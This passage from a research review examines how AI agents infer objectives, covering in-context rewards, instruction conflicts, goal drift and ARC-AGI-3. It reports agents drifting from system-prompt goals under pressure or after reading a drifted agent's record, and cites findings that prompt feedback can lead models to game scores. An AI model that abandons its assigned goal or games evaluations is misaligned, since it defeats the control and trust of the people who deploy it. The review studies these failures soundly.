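On the reward view, an agent able to learn from penalties would leave the guide. This agent may have wanted reward but been unable to learn from penalties. In that case, though, its choices during the test give no evidence that reward was its goal. Bhoopchand and colleagues also found a neuron whose activity spiked whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whatever reward it received there. This is only one of the 512 neurons in the agent's memory, so others may well have tracked reward.

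The result fits the third view most easily. An agent could have scored highly in training by following a guide when there was one and otherwise repeating the guide's route, without checking whether the guide was right. As it adapted, the agent looked like it was inferring the task because, in training, copying the guide and inferring the task led to the same behaviour.

Both groups suggest training with a wider range of guides, including bad ones. Shah and colleagues tested a similar remedy in CoinRun, a video game where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. Agents trained that way ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle. In another version, they scattered the coin over the last 20% of the level during training, so that reaching the end no longer always meant getting the coin. This small change was enough to make the agent collect the coin wherever it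 was.

### Learning from a number in the prompt

The sphere agent had rewards among its inputs but seems not to have learned from them. Song and colleagues claim that language models, by contrast, can improve by reinforcement learning from numerical rewards in their prompts. Besides the Game of 24, they tested models on creative writing, simulated science experiments in the text environment ScienceWorld, and two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT.

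They compared their method with two kinds of self-revision. In Self-Refine, the model writes feedback on its own answer and then revises it. In Reflexion, it writes reflections on past attempts to guide later ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, except for ScienceWorld, where it gives the best score so far out of 100.

| Task and model | Numerical rewards | Self-Refine | Reflexion |
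|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4.1 | 90 | 47 | 44 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini | 88 | 83 | 74 |
| HMMT, Qwen3-32B | 33 | 17 | 23 |
| AIME, Qwen3-32B | 47 | 43 | 33 |
| AIME, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode | 80 | 83 | 70 |

In creative writing, an automated judge preferred the reward method's text to Self-Refine's 86% of the time and to Reflexion's 59%. The reward method's advantage is large on some tasks and small or absent on others. The AIME percentages are consistent with a set of 30 problems, so each gap between the reward method and Self-Refine on AIME is probably a difference of one problem.

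Song and colleagues also varied the method. Performance fell when they set every reward to 0, and also when they kept only the three most recent attempts. When they asked only for new answers and gave no rewards, the best answers were much worse than with the full method, so the gain did not come just from making many attempts. But that version also lacked the instruction to build on the best attempts. And setting every reward to 0 still signals to the model that everything it tried failed. Flipping the scores, which made little difference in Kwon and colleagues' tests, is a cleaner check of whether the model uses the rewards.

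The test with unseen paper abstracts scored the model from 0 to 1 on how much of the real wording it recovered. The reward method scored 0.59, compared with 0.44 for picking the best of 1,024 independent attempts, 0.45 for Self-Refine and 0.46 for Reflexion. The model could still have improved by reusing wording from high-scoring attempts, which requires it to respond to the scores but not to have a goal of raising them.

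To see how a model processes the scores, Song and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B pairs of prompts that differed only in the reward labels. In one prompt all the rewards were 1, and in the other each was randomly 1 or 10. In 597 of 2,048 attention heads, attention to an attempt was significantly correlated with its label, compared with about 102 heads expected by chance. Of the 597, 249 attended more to attempts labelled as successes and 348 to those labelled as failures.

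The labels were random, so the heads were responding to the numbers and not to the quality of the writing. But the effect in each head may be tiny. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is statistically significant, and a correlation that weak would mean the reward explains less than 1% of the variation in attention. The experiment also did not test whether these heads change what the model writes. Attention in many heads could vary with the score while the answer hardly depends on it, which would reconcile this result with Kwon and colleagues' finding.

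The instructions clearly affected the model. In one version of the method, prompts alternately asked for something completely different from every earlier attempt and for the best possible answer. On the Game of 24, the success rate rose and fell as the prompts alternated. The instruction to explore could therefore lead the model to give lower-scoring answers, although exploring may improve scores later. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that feedback in the prompt can also lead models to game the score.

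### When words pull against rewards

A bandit task makes it easier to set words against rewards, because the experimenter can give the worst option the most attractive name. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) did this with a plain bandit task, a farming task and a clothing recommendation task. Some names hinted at the better option and others were misleading. The names could draw language models well away from the option with the better rewards, but they cannot affect a standard bandit algorithm, which uses only the rewards. General knowledge biased the models more in the clothing task than in the farming task.

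A name can act as a prior, even though it is not an instruction. Someone who knows about clothes can reasonably expect a coat to suit a customer in winter, and should need several bad results to change her mind. So it is reasonable for names to have some influence, but an agent that collects too few rewards can't correct the prior. One model, OLMo, hardly explored unless the prompt explicitly described the task as a bandit game.

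Adding a warning about the names and an instruction to explore made models try many more of the options. Both additions usually reduced the reward the models lost when the names were misleading, and usually increased it when the names were helpful. The extra instructions therefore made the models rely less on the names, but didn't make them better at judging the evidence in general.

Small models can have trouble learning from failure even without a misleading name. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small language-model agents that often repeat a call to a software tool just after seeing it fail. Across the whole set of tasks, adding an instruction made no difference, but replacing the exact record of the failure with a more abstract one reduced the repetition. In the worst case, the agent wrote the same call six times. When the experimenters banned exact repeats, it wrote the old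 call with extra text added, such as pieces of the error message.

These agents seemed more likely to make a call if it was already in the prompt, whether or not it had worked. A reward-seeking agent would treat a failed call as evidence against repeating it. Kwon and colleagues similarly found that past attempts increased duplication even without scores.

### Instructions against examples

Shah and colleagues also describe an early case involving a language model, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. They told Gopher it was a system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3, asks for any unknown values, and answers once it knows them all. They added ten sample dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. According to the description, it should have answered at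 once, but in every example the system had asked a question first.

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) set a single example against an explicit instruction. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another (for instance, "letter" as "mouse") and asked it to complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 ordered word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the normal word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

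They then inserted one sentence, without comment, between the instruction and the question. Adding "The letter eats crumbs", which uses the words as instructed, changed little. Adding an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs switched the model's preference back to "mouse". When the inserted sentence used the words in the opposite way to the instruction, the model's completions resembled those it gives under the opposite instruction.

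Without an instruction, the same odd sentences had almost no effect, so the result doesn't show that examples outweigh instructions. If the model added up the evidence from each source, a sentence that is weak by itself should not override an instruction that is strong by itself. The model may learn from the instruction that the words have changed meaning, and the sentence may then influence which new meaning it gives them. If so, the model uses the example to interpret the instruction rather than choosing between the two.

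Goworek and Dubossarsky describe work by Camassa and Shiller (2026), who found that after enough contradictory demonstrations, models can stop following an instruction and follow the demonstrated pattern instead. Bigelow and colleagues' equation would lead one to expect this, since an instruction makes the instructed behavior more likely at first, but further examples can eventually outweigh it. Scores on standard capability tests were poor predictors of which models would switch.

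A model can also fail to follow an instruction out of habit, even with no examples in the prompt. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) proposes a test for small models that keeps the input the same but changes the instruction from the normal task to a clearly defined alternative. If the model still gives the right answer to the normal task, it has ignored the instruction and done what it usually does. The equivalent test in the dark room is to name a new square and see whether the agent walks to the old one.

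### Keeping an assigned goal over many steps

The conflicts that matter most for goals unfold over many actions. *Technical Report* (2025) studied "goal drift" by giving language-model agents a goal in their system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and then pressuring them to pursue something else. Every agent drifted to some extent, and drifted further after working longer towards an intermediate goal. Telling the agents that maximising profits was their "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly.

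More emphatic wording in a prompt could strengthen the agent's goal or just make it clearer that the user has not changed her mind. An agent that drifts from the goal under a less emphatic prompt may have taken the new pressure as evidence of what the user now wants.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in a simulated stock-trading environment. Most resisted direct pressure to abandon their assigned goal, but they often drifted from it when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings tested.

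The record may partly demonstrate what to do and partly indicate which agent the model is supposed to be. Either way, the model closely resembles the sphere agent. Both continued a course of action that someone else had begun, even though the sphere agent's rewards and the model's instruction showed that it was the wrong one.

Newer models resisted direct pressure better than earlier ones, so training or scale seems to have helped. But resistance to an inherited record of another agent abandoning the goal varied considerably between model families and prompt versions, so these experiments show no simple trend with model size. This resistance was also poorly predicted by how well a model follows the *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks some sources of instructions above others. A model can obey the higher-ranked of two instructions and still abandon its assigned goal after reading such a record,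 so its behaviour does not come from one fixed ranking of everything in its prompt.

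## How language-model agents find the objective of an unfamiliar game

The models in the goal-drift experiments were given a goal and had to keep it. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games for testing AI systems, nobody tells the player how to win, so the player has to work it out by acting and watching what changes. This makes it a better test of whether an agent can infer an objective than most of the experiments so far, in which the agent either knew its objective or had met very similar ones in training.

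### The games and the scores

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games with at least six levels each, played on a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. On each turn the player presses a key, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and nothing changes between turns. A level ends when the player reaches its winning state. The designers leave out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes completes it. Later levels combine what the player has learned. In one game, black pieces move together with their mirror images, and the player must cover every yellow target.

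The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a fairly efficient human finishes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and official runs stop an agent that uses five times as many actions as the human. An agent that completed the first two levels of every six-level game as slowly as these rules allow would score about 0.6%.

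Some people can solve each game without training, though not everybody can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it.

In March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different *harness*, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. This harness used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

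In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a harness that shows the model each frame as an image and lets it look back at any earlier frame. With this harness, Opus 5 scored 100% on the 25 public games. These games are easier than the private ones used for the official scores, so this result is not directly comparable with them.

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | Private | Official | 0.5% |
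| Claude Opus 5, July | Private | Official | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Private | Provider's context management | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | Official | 40.68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | VISTA | 100% |

To find out which parts of the harness mattered, Han and colleagues added them one at a time for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its official score on the public games was 13.33%, with each frame given as a grid of numbers. With images instead, it scored 47.32%. Longer time and action limits raised this to 51.66%, and a continuous conversation raised it to 65.82%. Adding written notes and an instruction to build a model of the game raised it to 70.05%. Letting the model look back at stored frames raised it to 94.10%, the largest gain after the switch to images. A tool for reading exact pixel values raised it to 99%.

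None of these changes revealed how to win. Much of the model's low official score therefore came from trouble seeing and remembering the game, so a low score is poor evidence that a model can't infer objectives. A high score on the public games is also less impressive because, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, both models were released after the games and may have trained on them.

The ARC Prize Foundation has a different concern, that a specialised harness can contain its designers' understanding of the games. A harness built at Duke University for three of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a third game. The official leaderboard therefore excludes harnesses made for the benchmark.

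### Being told to win

The designers list *goal-setting* among the abilities they want to test. They define it as identifying interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions, and say the agent must decide what to aim for from its "own intrinsic drive" and cues in the game. They also write that the agent is "never told the objective", but in official runs the prompt given to every model begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

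Other set-ups are similar. Han and colleagues told their models to complete the game in as few actions as possible. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) used one general description for all the games, which stated the objective and explained the controls but gave no game-specific rules. A run ended when the agent reached a state labelled "WIN" or used too many actions on one level.

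The agent therefore has a general objective from the start and infers its specific content. Suppose a teacher tells a student to read the first book on a list. The student sees that it is *Middlemarch* and goes to the library for it. She does what she would have done if the teacher had named the book, but she learned the title from the list. If she then finds out that she had last year's list, she will look for another book, although her instructions haven't changed.

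A model that has been told to win should treat its idea of the winning state as a guess. If it covers every yellow target and the level doesn't end, for example, it should conclude that it was wrong about the game and look for another way to win. This fits the reward view best, with winning in place of reward. The aim of winning stays constant across games, and the model learns what counts as winning in each one. However, the aim came from the prompt, so this behavior gives no reason to think the model pursues the rewards it was trained on.

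On the first view, covering the targets counts as a goal because it shapes the plan, although here it would be only a subgoal of winning. To test this, an experimenter could let a model complete two or three levels and then tell it to play for as long as possible *without* winning, an instruction a language model should understand. If the model then kept one yellow target uncovered, it would be using what it learned about winning to avoid winning. That would be good evidence that it stores the winning condition as knowledge, separately from its aim. If it went on covering all the targets, it might have adopted that as a goal, or it might just be repeating what had worked before.

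An early competition, held in the summer of 2025 on a preview of the games, gives some support to the third view. The winning entry was a network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and so which were worth trying. It scored 12.58% on hidden games and completed 18 levels. The designers say that it explored as many actions as it could so that it might find a winning combination by chance. A program like this can complete levels without identifying the game's objective.

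Searching until something works takes many actions, so it is harder to explain Opus 5's results with VISTA that way. It finished the 25 public games in 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. A player this efficient probably formed an idea of the winning state and planned towards it, unless it already knew the games. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on private games make such prior knowledge a less likely explanation for the strongest models, but those scores don't show how a model reached its solution.

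None of these set-ups tests goal-setting as the designers define it. To test it, researchers would have to give the model an unexplained grid and some buttons, without mentioning winning, and see what it does. The model would probably still try to win, because its training text is full of people trying to win games. That would be a more interesting result than success at a goal taken from the prompt, because the model would have brought the goal from training.

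### Candidate goals

Scores show whether a player found the objective but reveal little about how. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud while they played the public games. The instructions said that each game's goal was unknown and that players should try to win. The dataset contains 144 successful playthroughs by 64 people, with their recorded speech matched to their actions. Liu and colleagues compared these with published records of language-model agents, including 119 successful runs with VISTA and two other harnesses.

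On 57 occasions, a person had not determined the goal of a level, and on 36 of these the person had at least one candidate in mind. Models had not determined the goal on 83 occasions and named candidates on 79 of them. In one game, a Claude model wrote that it did not yet know the goal and considered two possibilities, aligning a shape with a target or fitting it into a template. It then used the game's responses to identify the goal.

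This looks like a belief about the task that is divided between possibilities. People sometimes settled on a candidate goal before seeing any sign that it was right. One player decided that a green endpoint was the goal and started moving towards it about ten actions before reaching it. The player guessed this from how the game looked, and the guess seems to have directed the moves that followed.

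Players did much of their exploring while also trying to win. Of people's actions, 47.2% were aimed only at a goal, 9.1% only at gathering information and 28.4% at both. For the successful models, the figures were 57.1%, 11.9% and 30.5%. In a game about joining shapes, one person tried a connection to "see what happens". That move could either complete the level or show which connections work.

People explored something unfamiliar without a hypothesis more often than the models did, in 40.6% of their information-seeking actions compared with 10.7%. The difference is hard to interpret because another 35.5% of the models' information-seeking actions combined several purposes. In both groups, about half of information-seeking actions tested a specific hypothesis.

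People and models also both revised false beliefs about how a game worked. Liu and colleagues recorded 15 such beliefs in the human playthroughs and 593 in the models' runs. People later corrected 11 of theirs, and the models corrected 451. These counts probably exaggerate how much more the models misunderstood, because the models wrote down their understanding in notes and code, which made their mistakes easier to find, while people often say only a few words when they realise something.

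The same problem affects the comparison of candidate goals. Han and colleagues' prompt told the model to build an account of the game that it could revise and to state what it expected before each action. As one would expect, models using their harness named more possibilities. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, although people checked samples and found few errors. The analysis also leaves out failed playthroughs, which might have included players who settled on the wrong goal and never gave it up.

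### Answering before the evidence is in

A player who names a candidate goal and then moves towards it may be acting on that guess. But the same experience could also have produced the words and the move separately, in which case changing the words would not change the move. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's moves can fail to match the goal it states.

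The experiments tested three fairly small models that process both images and text. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent can lift cups before it answers. Before each action, it writes a *belief line* listing the answers it still considers possible. If it has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, the line should read "Possible: cups 2, 4". Answering at that point would give it a 50% chance of being right, while lifting one more cup would show where the cylinder is.

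The agents often answered before they had enough evidence. Sin and colleagues looked at turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent itself still listed several possible answers. The untrained agents committed to an answer on between 3% and 68% of these turns, depending on the model and the set of tasks, even though they were prompted to wait until the evidence identified the answer.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't solve this, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer. In Sin and colleagues' method, the simulator has the rules of each training task, so it can calculate the exact probability an ideal agent would give every possible answer after each observation. A "teacher" procedure uses these probabilities to look ahead and work out which actions are worth taking. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would choose the same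 action. In the example with two cups left, lifting either cup earns roughly 0, and guessing earns −7.42 whether or not the guess is right.

After this training, the agents committed on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their line named several answers. Their accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points across three models and three sets of tasks, two of which they had not trained on. The share of episodes in which they answered with sufficient evidence also rose:

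| Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Games like those in training | 8% | 51% |
| Visual puzzles seen through a small window | 0.4% | 12% |
| Simulated household tasks | 36% | 74% |

The agents improved mainly because they kept looking when they had written in their belief lines that the answer was open, not because they understood their evidence better. Their belief lines were not consistently more accurate, and each step added about as much information as before.

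The reward never depended on the belief line. When Sin and colleagues instead rewarded one model only for the quality of its line, the model's accuracy stayed the same on the training games but fell on the other two sets, from 18.2% to 14.6% and from 34.0% to 19.7%. Rewarding both actions and the line made two models' lines more accurate on the training games but did not improve their answers, so teaching an agent to describe its uncertainty is evidently different from teaching it to act on it.

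However, once the line named a single answer and the agent committed, the agent gave that answer at least 96% of the time, both before and after training. Before training, the line matched *what* the agents answered much better than *when* they answered. The closer link after training also had a drawback: on some tasks the agents misread observations that settled the question, wrote down the wrong answer and then gave it.

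In these tasks, unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the agent knows its objective from the start. It has to find the red cylinder, and only the cylinder's location is hidden. The experiments therefore test beliefs about a fact rather than guesses about an objective, but there is no obvious reason why a written guess about how to win should affect a model's actions more than a written belief about a fact does.

### Using what the agent already has

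Rodionov found a similar gap between having information and using it. He compared two versions of an agent that differed in one instruction. One was told to continue until it had finished, and the other to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. When the second agent reported, a simple program reminded it of the goal and told it to carry on, but gave no advice about the game. The instruction to stop and report raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort.

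The agent also did better when a program restarted the level for it after a loss. The agent already had a description of when to restart, so the program added no information. This change closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap between the general agent and one designed for ARC-AGI-3. These gains might come from using the goal and the rules better, but the second instruction also led the agent to use more computation, and Rodionov's experiments don't separate these explanations.

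More experience does not always help. In a separate set of mazes, Rodionov gave agents seven tutorial mazes with open maps before a maze whose map was hidden. The tutorials lowered the scores of agents using GPT-5.5 in every comparison. For agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, the tutorials helped at one level of effort and had small, mixed effects at the other.

One remedy is to train an agent on several attempts at the same task, as RL² did for small recurrent networks. Jiang and colleagues presented LaMer, a version for language models, at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. LaMer credits each attempt with rewards from later ones, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. Between attempts the model writes a reflection on what happened, which stays in its context for the next attempt.

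LaMer outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on Webshop, a simulated online shop. It also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks. This fits the earlier account of exploration as a means to later reward, but it is weaker evidence of how agents infer an objective, because in Webshop, for instance, the agent receives a description of the product to buy.

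LaMer might work because its reflections state useful conclusions, or because training on several attempts teaches the model to use the record of those attempts, with or without a written conclusion. Replacing each reflection with one from a different task, while keeping the record of attempts the same, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Does the written guess guide the plan?

The same question applies to the notes in VISTA for ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 4 percentage points when the notes were added, but the same step also added the instruction to build a model of the game. Notes also preserve facts about the controls and the layout when the conversation becomes too long to keep in full. The gain could therefore have nothing to do with what the model writes in its notes about the objective.

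Editing the notes would be more informative. Suppose a model has written that it must cover every yellow target. The experimenter changes only "yellow" to "red" and lets the model continue from a fresh context, when it relies most on its notes. The experimenter would also need to block access to earlier frames, or the model could look back and discover the change. If the model then heads for the red targets, the written guess guides its plan. If it still covers the yellow ones, either it has worked out the objective again from the current picture or the note had little effect on its plan in the first place.

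This applies the earlier transplant test to text, which is much easier to change precisely than the internal activity researchers patched in GPT-OSS-20B. But a model might follow an edited note only because its harness had told it to use its notes. Changing a note about the colour of the border, which is irrelevant to winning, would show whether an edit disrupts the model's play regardless of its content.

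If the model covered the red squares, the level would not end. The model would then look for another winning condition if it held the note as a belief about how to win, but not if it had adopted the note as a goal.
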